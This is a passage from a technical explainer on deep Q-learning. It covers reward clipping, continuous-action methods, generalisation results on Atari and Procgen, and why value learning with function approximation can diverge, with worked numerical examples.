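The delay also slows learning. In a table with frozen targets, a reward's effect could travel back by only one transition per copy, and there are 5,000 copies in 50 million steps. A network can spread the effect faster by generalising, but its improved estimates don't change the targets until the next copy. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, instead moved the target weights a small fraction of the way towards the current ones at every gradient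 step. They acknowledge that this may slow learning, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed the delay.

### What reward clipping hides

Atari games score on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Since the size of a gradient depends on the size of the error, a step size that suits one game may be far too large or too small for another. DQN therefore limits every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. With a discount rate of 0.99, this also keeps every correct action value between −100 and 100.

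Clipping rewards makes the task easier to learn but also changes it, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, three pellets count for three times as much as a ghost worth 1,600 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much.

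Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, keeps the original rewards. It tracks the running average and spread of the targets and trains the network on rescaled targets. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the estimates in original units stay the same. Some adjustment is necessary because, in tests without clipping or Pop-Art, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this to just under 10,000, and Pop-Art to less than 100.

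With Pop-Art, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. But learning from the original rewards did not always lead to better play. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount rate, which makes both agents disregard rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Across 57 games, the median difference between the two methods was close to zero.

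Clipping works well on Atari partly because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many of the games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards in training but reports the original scores. If a delivery robot earns 1 for saving a second and loses 1,000 for hitting a person, clipping would make the two equally important. A designer with a single task can instead divide all the rewards by a constant, which keeps their proportions.

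### What the 2013 version lacked

The 2013 version already had the replay buffer, frame skipping, clipped rewards and one output per action. The main additions in 2015 were the target network, error clipping and a larger network.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filters | 16, 32 | 32, 64, 64 |
| Fully connected units | 256 | 512 |
| Weights used for targets | current | copied every 10,000 steps |
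| Error clipping | no | yes |
| Games | 7 | 49 |

Mnih and colleagues wrote the 2013 loss with the older weights held fixed, but the algorithm they list uses the current weights for both the prediction and the target. They had no trouble with divergence in their seven games. They trained for 10 million frames. The 2013 paper does not specify whether that includes skipped frames, so training lasted either a fifth or a twentieth as long as in 2015.

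### Why the list of actions has to be short

The inputs to a DQN can be continuous, so a designer can feed in joint angles and speeds directly, without dividing them into bins. Continuous actions are harder to handle, because the algorithm needs the largest action value both to choose an action and to compute a target. When the network has one output per action, the algorithm can compare the outputs. But a motor voltage can take infinitely many values, and, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, a network cannot have an output for each. If the network took the voltage as an input instead, the algorithm would have to search for the best voltage every time it needed the largest value. With one search to choose each action and 32 to compute targets at every fourth agent step, it would run about nine searches per agent step. Lillicrap and colleagues consider such searches too slow to be practical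 with large networks.

A designer can divide the range of each motor into a few settings. In the Atari games Pong and Breakout, for example, players originally turned a continuous knob, which the emulator's research interface reduces to a few discrete movements. But with several motors, the number of combinations grows exponentially, just as the number of states does in a table. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints. Three settings per joint, which is about as coarse as possible, give 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and ten settings give 10 million. The agent would have to try a large share of these combinations to learn which are good, because giving each one a separate output ignores the fact that two combinations may be almost identical.

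DDPG trains a second network, the actor, to choose the action. The actor takes the state and outputs a voltage for each motor. The other network, the critic, takes the state and the voltages and estimates their value. The critic learns as in a DQN, with a replay buffer and target networks, except that its target uses the value of the actor's choice in the next state instead of the maximum value over all actions. The actor learns from the critic's gradient. If the critic's estimate rises as the voltage on one motor increases, a gradient step changes the actor's weights so that it outputs a slightly higher voltage in that state. For exploration, the program adds random noise to the actor's output. The method learned more than 20 simulated control tasks with the same settings, including walking and driving. It needs four networks, because the actor and the critic each have a target copy, and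 the accuracy of the critic's estimates limits how good the actor can become.

Later work has made discretisation more practical by giving each motor its own small set of outputs. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) allowed only the two extreme settings of each motor and computed the value of a combination as the average of one value per motor. The program maximises this average by picking the better setting for each motor separately. An arm with seven joints then needs 14 outputs instead of 2⁷ = 128. This method matched the best actor-critic methods on standard simulated tasks, whether it learned from images or from measurements such as joint angles. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) describes other options, including a value formula whose maximum the program can calculate directly.

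Averaging has a similar limitation to the weighted sums in the previous section. Each motor's values can depend on the whole state, but not on what the other motors are doing at that moment. For example, the average cannot represent a task in which two grippers are useful only when both push or both pull.

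## How far does a Deep Q-Network generalise?

The DeepMind group trained a separate network for each of its 49 Atari games, starting from random weights. The network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong, as Hanna points out in a University of Wisconsin lecture. The 2015 results are therefore evidence about generalisation within a task, where the agent makes useful estimates for unvisited states of a game it has practised. Other experiments have tested DQN on new tasks, such as levels or game modes absent from training, and it has done much worse.

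### The 2015 Atari results

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a professional games tester, who had about two hours to practise each game, and with an agent that chose its actions at random. They expressed each score as a percentage of the distance between the two:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327 per cent. DQN's normalised score was above 75 per cent in 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier learning methods in 43. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first reward.

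These scores measure how well the agent plays, and they measure generalisation only indirectly. In a deterministic emulator, an agent could in principle score well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The random idle frames at the start of each game make this harder, and in the tests Mnih and colleagues also made the agent choose a random action 5 per cent of the time. One random move in Breakout changes the path of the ball from then on, so the agent soon reaches screens that never occurred in training. It could hardly keep scoring in the hundreds without usable value estimates for those screens.

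Mnih and colleagues also looked at how the network represents different screens. They let a trained agent play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the outputs of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. They then plotted these outputs with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. Screens that looked alike were usually neighbours, but so were some that looked different and had similar values. For example, the orange shields that protect the player matter little near the end of a level, and screens from that stage lay close together even when their shields differed.

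The last layer computes each action value as a weighted sum of those 512 outputs, so two states with nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same values. States with the same values can still have very different outputs, because different outputs can give the same sum. The map therefore suggests that the network learned to ignore some visual differences that don't affect the score. However, it is an illustration from one game and doesn't measure how often the network is right to ignore such differences.

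### A linear layer in place of the network

Mnih and colleagues tested how much the network contributed by replacing it with a single linear layer while keeping the replay buffer and the target network. They trained both versions on five games for 10 million frames, a fifth as long as the main experiment, with three step sizes. The table gives the highest average score each version reached during training.

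| Game | Linear layer | DQN | DQN's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.0 | 316.8 | 106 |
| Enduro | 62.0 | 1,006.3 | 16 |
| River Raid | 2,346.9 | 7,446.6 | 3.2 |
| Seaquest | 656.9 | 2,894.4 | 4.4 |
| Space Invaders | 301.3 | 1,088.9 | 3.6 |

The linear layer has one weight per action for each of the 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. A bright pixel in a given place adds the same amount to the value of "move left" wherever the paddle is. The layer therefore cannot represent whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, which is almost all the agent needs to know in Breakout.

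The test removed the network's learned features, convolutional filters and nonlinear units all at once. The results show that a weighted sum of raw pixels is inadequate, but not whether a designer could supply features as good as the learned ones.

### How much fixed features can achieve

Liang and colleagues addressed this with the linear agent described earlier. The agent already used pairs of colours on a single screen, and they added pairs that link the current screen to the one five frames earlier, which capture movement. The added pairs raised the average score in 40 of 49 games.

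Their final step was a simple form of object detection. The program groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs" and records the position of each blob instead of every pixel. A screen contains anything from 6 blobs in Pong to 412 in Battle Zone. The complete feature set, Blob-PROST, has almost 115 million possible features, most of which never occur. (PROST stands for pairwise relative offsets in space and time.)

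The table shows average scores after each addition, next to DQN's published scores. All the agents trained for 200 million emulator frames.

| Game | Pairs on one screen | With movement | With blobs | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Freeway | 23.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 401 |

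Liang and colleagues ran Blob-PROST 24 times on each game and compared the middle run, the twelfth best, with DQN's single published run. The middle run did better in 21 of the 49 games, and in three others the difference was not statistically significant. It reached 75 per cent of the human score in 20 games, while DQN did so in 29. The best of the 24 runs beat DQN in 32 games, but picking the best of many runs overstates an algorithm's performance. Liang and colleagues judged their method probably slightly worse than DQN overall.

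They also criticised how the DeepMind group had evaluated DQN:

- The group trained DQN only once per game. The spread it published came from 30 test games with the same weights, so it gives no idea of how much the score would change if someone trained the network again.
- It tested the agent every 4 million frames and reported the score of the best weights. In Up 'n Down, many of Liang and colleagues' own runs improved steadily and then collapsed for good. Choosing the best weights would hide such a collapse.
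- It gave DQN information about each game, namely which joystick actions have a distinct effect and when the player loses a life.
- The earlier methods that DQN beat in 43 games had trained on far less data.

To allow a comparison, Liang and colleagues also restricted the joystick actions, but they did not use the loss of lives and they tested the final weights.

Learned features contributed more to DQN's improvement in some games than in others. In Pong and Freeway, features for relative positions and movement are enough to match DQN. In Breakout, DQN scored more than eight times as much as Blob-PROST. Liang and colleagues suggest that games like Breakout require a view of the whole screen, which features describing only two objects at a time cannot provide. DQN also did well in shooting games, where a player must predict where a moving target will be.

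Built-in spatial structure therefore seems to explain most of the improvement over earlier linear methods in nearly half of the games. In the others, learning features made a further difference, sometimes a very large one. These results don't allow a more exact division, because DQN has only one run per game and Blob-PROST used a different learning rule, a version of Sarsa, without a replay buffer.

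### Learned features with a linear value function

A more recent experiment tested a different combination: learned features, with values computed as a weighted sum of them. It used MR.Q, a Q-learning method that Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) designed in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to work with the same settings on games and simulated robots. In MR.Q, a deep network called the encoder turns a state and an action into a list of numbers. The encoder learns by predicting the reward, the encoding of the next state and whether the episode will end. A second network computes the action value from the encoder's list, and its errors do not change the encoder.

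Fujimoto and colleagues replaced only the second network with a linear function, so the encoder was still a deep network that learned its features. On Atari games, the average score fell by 1.35, on a scale where 1 is the gap between random play and the human reference. On simulated robots, where the maximum is 1,000 points, the average fell by about 580 when the agent received measurements such as joint angles, and by about 410 when it received images.

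So a weighted sum cannot always compute values from features that predict what happens next. A DQN's last layer is also linear, but the temporal-difference error trains all the earlier layers to suit it. When Fujimoto and colleagues tried this kind of training, with the encoder trained together with the value network instead of on predictions, the Atari score fell by 0.78. These results suggest that the temporal-difference error alone produces relatively poor features, and that even good features may need a nonlinear function on top. The experiment doesn't show whether hand-designed features could do as well, because every version learned its own.

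### Atari scores since 2015

Researchers have since greatly improved DQN's final scores and reduced the amount of practice it needs. They now usually give human-normalised scores as fractions, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. Many report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. A plain average can be misleading, because a score of ten times the human reference in a game like Breakout can offset failures in other games.

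Agent57, a distant descendant of DQN with added memory and a reward for exploring, was the first to beat the human reference in all 57 games of the usual benchmark. It trained on 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an improved version that achieved the same result in 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. The original DQN trained for about half as long as MEME.

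The Atari 100K benchmark allows only 100,000 agent steps, or less than two hours of play, on each of 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reported an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 0.84 for BBF, which extends DQN with a larger network and more training on each transition. A version with an ensemble of value estimates reached 0.96. Averaged over the middle half of results, a method from DQN's family now plays about as well as the human reference after roughly as much practice as the 2015 tester had.

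DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, has outscored several value-based methods on Atari 100K. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists mean scores of 1.25 for DreamerV3, 0.93 for its own Q-learning method, 0.91 for MR.Q and 0.54 for Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements. Despite its high mean, DreamerV3 scored 0 in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) found that an agent can score 23 in that game by repeating a single action.

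Rankings can also depend on how researchers measure performance. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compared several agents over 200 million frames on a set of difficult games. Two of DQN's successors, Rainbow and IQN, swapped ranks when the score covered all of training instead of the last tenth.

All of these experiments tested the agent on the game it was trained on, so an agent can set a record without being able to play a slightly different game.

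### Altered versions of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes and difficulty levels, which change things like the speed of the cars or the size of the player's ship. Farebrother and colleagues used them to test DQN on new tasks. They trained it on the default versions of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders for 50 million frames, then measured its scores in nine other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on each of the nine. They averaged the scores over five runs.

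The table shows five of the nine versions. The last column gives the score from repeating whichever single action works best.

| Change from the default game | DQN trained on the default | The same with regularisation | DQN trained on the changed game | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: buses, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
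| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until the ball hits one | 43 | 31 | 68 | 2 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |

When some of the cars in Freeway changed speed, a DQN trained on the original game scored about half as much as a network trained on the changed version, although a person who had learned to go up and avoid cars could still do so. With heavier traffic and buses, the DQN did worse than an agent that never looks at the screen. In Hero, the agent could reach level 3 or 4 from the beginning but scored almost nothing when it started at level 5, even though that level adds very little that is new. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early levels.

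They also tested the agent in the other versions every 500,000 frames during training. In two of the three altered versions of Freeway, its score rose and then fell, while its play in the default version kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model becomes more specialised to its training examples and performs worse on new ones.

Two standard remedies for overfitting helped somewhat. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on a few of them. Together they raised the score in seven of the nine versions, but in most cases a network trained from scratch on the new version still scored much higher.

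The remedies were more useful when the agent could continue training. Farebrother and colleagues took the network trained on the default game and trained it for another 50 million frames on the new version. In Freeway with heavier traffic, the regularised network reached 25.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a new network trained on that version for 100 million frames. Part of this advantage may arise because rewards are very rare in that version, and an agent that already tends to move up finds them sooner. In Hero from level 5, the regularised network reached 4,105 points and the unregularised one 497, while a new network trained for 100 million frames reached 5,027.

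Image recognition researchers often keep only the early layers, which detect simple shapes, and retrain the later ones from random weights. Here, however, keeping the whole network worked best in seven of the nine versions, so the later layers, which turn features into values, were also worth keeping.

These tests are demanding because each agent trained on only one version. If the cars in training always move at the same speeds, an agent can do well by timing its crossing, and nothing in its training distinguishes this habit from the more general skill of avoiding cars. An agent would have a fairer chance of learning the general skill if it trained on many versions.

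### Generated levels and the overfitting of values

Procgen is a collection of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. In its standard test, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels it has never seen. The same program generates both sets, so the agent sees new layouts and backgrounds but no new rules.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that value-based agents compete well with other methods when tested in the environment they trained in, but fall behind on new levels. The leading methods on Procgen were built on PPO, which trains a network to output the probability of each action directly and uses value estimates only to help train it.

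One explanation is that learning accurate values can lead a network to memorise levels. Suppose a game gives a reward of 10 at the end of each level, the discount rate is 0.99, and the agent has to run to the right. If the end is 50 steps away, the value of running right is 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 6.1. If it is 200 steps away, the value is about 1.4. The opening screens may look the same apart from the background colour, and the best action is the same in both. But a network can predict both values correctly only if it recognises the level, for instance by its background. On a new level, that association is useless or misleading.

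The squared-error loss makes this worse, because the network reduces its error far more by identifying the level than by distinguishing the actions. In the shorter level, waiting one step before running reduces the value from 6.11 to 6.05. The agent's choice depends on this difference of 0.06, while the difference in value between the levels is almost 5.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found evidence of this effect in PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 Procgen levels. Agents trained on more levels played new levels better, but their value estimates had larger errors at the end of training. With few levels, the network could predict values accurately from accidental details. The paper proposes using separate networks for choosing actions and estimating values, so that details memorised by one do not affect the other. A DQN cannot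 separate these tasks, because it chooses actions by comparing their estimated values.

### Exploring more than the training levels require

Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, which applies even to tabular Q-learning. They trained two tabular agents on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agents always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. In the test, they started from a different corner, so their route crossed squares they had not needed to visit in training.

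One agent used epsilon-greedy exploration. The other added a bonus of c√(ln t / N) to the value of each action before choosing the largest, where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, after 1,000 steps, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of 0.26, and one tried once gets 2.6. The agent therefore keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried.

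Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the epsilon-greedy agent often did badly, and its results varied widely over 100 runs. The agent with the bonus found the best route almost every time. Neither agent used a network, so the failure came entirely from missing experience. In Procgen, exploration alone is not enough, since the exact screens of a new level never appear in training. But an agent that makes a mistake in a new level often ends up in a situation that a skilled player of the training levels rarely meets, so practice in getting out of such situations helps.

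To apply this to networks, Jiang and colleagues needed a substitute for counting visits, because almost every screen is new. Their method, EDE, extends QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. EDE has several sets of output layers that share the same convolutional layers, and it gives a bonus to actions on which the sets disagree. If all the sets predict that an action will bring 0 or 10 with equal probability, the outcome is uncertain, but more practice won't change that, so the action gets no bonus. If some sets predict 2 and others 8, the action gets a bonus because more practice should reduce the disagreement.

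After 25 million training steps, EDE's median score on new Procgen levels was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. EDE also beat PPO, and its average was close to that of IDAAC, the best PPO-based method at the time. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty was important, since two earlier exploration methods that mix them work well on Atari but did worse than plain DQN on Procgen. Part of the improvement may come from faster learning on the training levels rather than from better transfer, since good exploration helps with both. The ensemble also requires more computation.

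### Recent attempts to improve generalisation

Improvements that raise Atari scores do not necessarily help with generated levels. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) added a memory of the last 160 observations to Beyond the Rainbow, one of the strongest DQN variants that can train on a desktop computer. The addition raised the interquartile mean across the Atari games by 35.6 per cent. On Procgen, it helped considerably in a few games, such as CoinRun, but had little effect on the overall score. Clark and colleagues think that many Procgen games do not require memory.

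Another approach is to let the agent plan ahead instead of relying only on values it learned in training. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that simulate the consequences of their actions with a learned model. When planning, they consider only the few objects that matter for the current decision. This significantly improved their performance on tasks outside the training set. Planning also introduced a new kind of error, in which many agents tried to reach situations that their models had generated but that could not occur. Zhao trained a separate network to recognise and reject such targets, which improved several kinds of planning agent.

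*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) connects poor generalisation with unstable learning. Its method limits how strongly errors in the value estimates affect later targets. After training on 200 Procgen levels, the agent did better on new levels than the original PPO baseline, whose interquartile mean was 0.27. The improvement was largest in games whose levels vary most in appearance and layout. IDAAC and EDE had already outperformed PPO on Procgen, but the result suggests that bootstrapping, which can amplify errors when states share weights, may cause some of what looks like overfitting in value-based agents.

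## Why can value learning with a function diverge when a table does not?

When states share weights, an update that raises an estimate can also raise the target for that estimate. If the target keeps moving away, the estimates diverge, meaning they grow without limit. This can happen even when the function has only one weight.

### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains divergence with an example it credits to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. The agent always moves from the first of two states to the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is 0. The function estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Both estimates are correct when w = 0.

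Suppose the agent updates only the first state. The target is γ × 2w, so the temporal-difference error is 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w. The gradient of the first estimate is 1, and the update is:

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. Hanna uses these settings in a lecture, starting from w = 10.

| Updates | First estimate (w) | Target (1.98w) | Error |
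|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10.98 | 21.7 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 50.4 | 25.0 |
| 100 | about 115,000 | about 227,000 | about 113,000 |

The first update raises the first estimate by 0.98, but it also raises the second estimate by 1.96 and therefore the target by 1.94. The target rises about twice as much as the first estimate, so the gap between them grows. After 100 updates, w has grown about 11,500-fold, even though every reward was zero and the function can represent the correct values.

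A smaller step size only delays the growth. With α = 0.001, w takes about 9,500 updates to grow as much. The discount rate matters more, because w shrinks whenever γ is below 0.5. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes w = 0 as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that a weight of exactly 0 stays there but any other starting value moves away.

### Why a table is safe

In a table, the two states have separate entries, say 10 and 20. Updating the first leaves the second at 20, so the target stays at 19.8 and each update closes a tenth of the gap. The first entry settles at 19.8, which is wrong but finite. Once the agent also updates the second entry, that entry falls to 0, and the first then falls to 0 as well.

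The same holds for larger tables because discounting shrinks errors. If every entry is within 20 of its correct value and γ is 0.99, every expected target is within 19.8 of the correct value. Moving the entries towards their targets therefore reduces the largest error over time.

With a function, the agent must also fit the targets using shared weights, which can increase the error again. In the two-state example, w = 10 gives estimates of 10 and 20, so the largest error is 20. The target for the first state is 19.8. If the agent fits that target exactly, w becomes 19.8 and the second estimate becomes 39.6. Discounting reduced the largest error by 1 per cent, from 20 to 19.8, but fitting then doubled it to 39.6.

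### Updating the second state as well

Suppose the second state ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the agent updates both states equally often. The second state's target is 0, its error is −2w and its gradient is 2, so its update changes w by 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so w quickly shrinks towards 0.

Updating both states equally often does not always prevent divergence. In van Hasselt and colleagues' version, the second state leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. Its target is then 1.98w, only slightly below its estimate of 2w, and its update multiplies w by 0.996. The agent would need 24 updates of the second state to undo one update of the first. An agent that updates states as often as it visits them easily makes that many, because it stays in the second state once it gets there. If the agent instead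 samples the two states equally often, its estimates diverge.

The number of weights also matters. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second weight, u, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With u fixed at 0, the second estimate is always twice the first, but an adjustable u allows the ratio to change. With equal sampling, the values at first seemed to diverge, then fell back and settled at the correct value of 0.

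### What a target network changes

With a target network, the target uses an older copy of the weight, w⁻, so it stays at 1.98w⁻ until the next copy. If the agent again updates only the first state and trains long enough between copies, w settles at 1.98w⁻. Each copy then sets w⁻ to this value, multiplying w⁻ by 1.98. After ten copies, the weight has grown about 926-fold.

When the weight is copied to the target network every 100 updates, it nearly doubles in the time it would take to grow 11,500-fold without a target network. The growth never stops, however. Van Hasselt and colleagues also conclude that a target network slows divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it.

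### Baird's counterexample

Learning can diverge even when the function has more weights than states, unlike the two-state function, which has fewer. Baird (1995) gave an example in *Residual Algorithms* that shows a lack of flexibility is not required for divergence. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the original problem has five outer states that all lead to one inner state. Sutton and Barto use a version with six outer states and one inner state, with eight weights for the seven states. All rewards are again zero.

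The estimate for outer state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and the estimate for the inner state is w₇ + 2w₈. Each state has its own weight, and all seven share w₈. The agent learns the value of always moving to the inner state, but it actually visits all seven states equally often.

Suppose w₇ is 10 and the other weights are 1. The outer estimates are then 3 and the inner estimate is 12. With γ = 0.99, every state has a target of 11.88, so the error is 8.88 for each outer state and −0.12 for the inner one. If the agent updates every state once from these starting weights, with a step size of 0.01, the six outer errors raise w₈ much more than the inner error lowers it. The outer estimates rise to 3.89, but the target rises to 12.93, so the error for each outer state grows from 8.88 to 9.04. Further updates make the weights grow without limit.

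The function has enough weights to give the seven states any values, so the divergence comes from how the updates are distributed across states. If the agent followed the policy it was learning about, it would move to the inner state and stay there. It would then update that state far more often than the outer ones, which would keep the shared weight bounded.

### The deadly triad

The divergence in these examples comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. DQN uses all three, and its replay buffer makes it even more off-policy.

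Removing any one of them prevents divergence in the two examples, but each has a cost:

- **Function approximation.** A table is stable, but it cannot generalise and soon becomes too large.
- **Bootstrapping.** The agent can use the total reward it actually receives as the target. In the two-state example the target is then 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. But the agent has to wait for the outcome, and the totals vary more because they include the randomness of every later step. They also reflect the actions the agent happened to take, including its exploratory ones.
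- **Off-policy learning.** The agent can use Sarsa instead, but it then cannot freely reuse old transitions, and its values include the effects of its own random moves.

Another option, proposed by Baird, is to keep all three but follow the full gradient, including the part that semi-gradient methods omit. In the two-state example, each update then multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.98², or about 0.90, so w shrinks. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such methods converge under mild conditions, even with nonlinear functions and off-policy data, though possibly only to a local minimum.

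Full-gradient methods reduce the temporal-difference errors, but this does not necessarily make the values accurate. Rawat and Rust (2026) show this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by adding a constant to all the correct values. With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 50 produce temporal-difference errors of only 0.5. A uniform shift does not change which action looks best, but other inaccuracies can.

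Later methods correct the semi-gradient update in other ways. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two most important. Both solve the divergence problem for estimating the values of a fixed policy, but Q-learning also has to find the best policy.

### What the early results cover

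Baird's example concerns linear functions and off-policy learning. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the weights of a linear function converge under on-policy learning, given suitable step sizes. In on-policy learning, the agent estimates the values of the behaviour that produces its data.

Their proof measures the average squared error, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. Computing the targets shrinks this error, and fitting a linear function to them cannot increase it. With off-policy data, the visits come from one policy and the targets follow another, so the argument fails. Even with on-policy data, the final estimates may be inaccurate. Sutton and Barto bound the squared error at 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any setting of the function's weights could achieve, or 100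 times at γ = 0.99.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found that a nonlinear function can diverge with on-policy data. In their example, a single weight moves the estimates for three states along a spiral, and learning drives the estimates outwards. The common summary that any two elements of the triad are safe together therefore holds for linear functions but not for neural networks in general. TD-Gammon learned on-policy with a neural network and worked well, although this theorem did not guarantee that it would.

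| Function | What the agent learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Best actions, off-policy | Converges if the agent keeps trying every pair |
| Linear | Values of its own fixed behaviour | Converges |
| Linear | Values of its own changing behaviour (Sarsa) | Can keep fluctuating within a bounded range |
| Linear | Best actions, off-policy | Can diverge |
| Nonlinear | Values of its own fixed behaviour | Can diverge |

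The third row refers to a result by Geoffrey Gordon. Changes in the estimates change the agent's behaviour, which changes the data and the estimates again. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*, a 1998 paper by Baird and Andrew Moore, also lists simple problems on which Q-learning and Sarsa fail to converge.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

These examples show that divergence is possible, but their designers built them to produce it. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how common it is in practice by training 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They ran each variant three times per game, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

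DQN's clipped rewards and discount rate limit correct values to a magnitude of at most 100, so the researchers counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit. This test is lenient because the values an agent can achieve are usually much smaller.

No run's value estimates grew without limit, or at least not far enough to cause a numerical error. But 61 per cent of the variants that used plain Q-learning, without a target network, produced impossible values at some point. The estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much as they did in the two-state example with the extra weight.

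The researchers varied all three elements of the triad. They reduced bootstrapping by adding up the actual rewards of several steps before using an estimate. They changed the function by using networks of four sizes, with 64 to 512 units in the fully connected layer. They made the data more off-policy by drawing transitions with large errors more often. The table shows the results for plain Q-learning, averaged over the other settings.

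| Change | Runs with impossible values before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of real rewards instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Strongly prioritised transitions instead of uniform sampling | 52% | 77% |

The theory of the triad predicts the first and third results. The second surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, with less interference between states. With double Q-learning, which combines a target network with a correction for overestimation, about 10 per cent of runs passed the limit regardless of network size.

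Runs with impossible value estimates usually played worse, but some agents had estimates of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well. An agent only compares the values of its actions, so it can choose well if they are all too high by a similar amount. The larger networks were unstable more often but also produced the best scores, so choosing the smallest network to keep the values plausible would probably produce a weaker player.

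The study supports the view that unlimited growth is rare in DQN on Atari games. However, its runs were only a tenth as long as the original DQN training, and all of them used clipped rewards and similar convolutional networks, so it does not establish a safe range of settings for other tasks.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Later researchers have proved that some forms of approximate Q-learning converge, but usually by changing the algorithm or making strong assumptions about the data or the function.

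One early approach restricts how the agent collects data. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo et al., 2008) gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges when the agent's behaviour is fixed. A later, similar condition requires that, for every setting of the weights, the average squared value of the actions the agent takes exceeds γ² times the average squared value of the actions rated highest under those weights.

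Suppose there are two actions, and some weights give them values of 10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent must choose the first action more than 98 per cent of the time to meet the condition. If other weights reverse the values, it must also choose the second action more than 98 per cent of the time, which is impossible. A table allows both sets of values, so it fails the condition even though tabular Q-learning converges. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but far from necessary.

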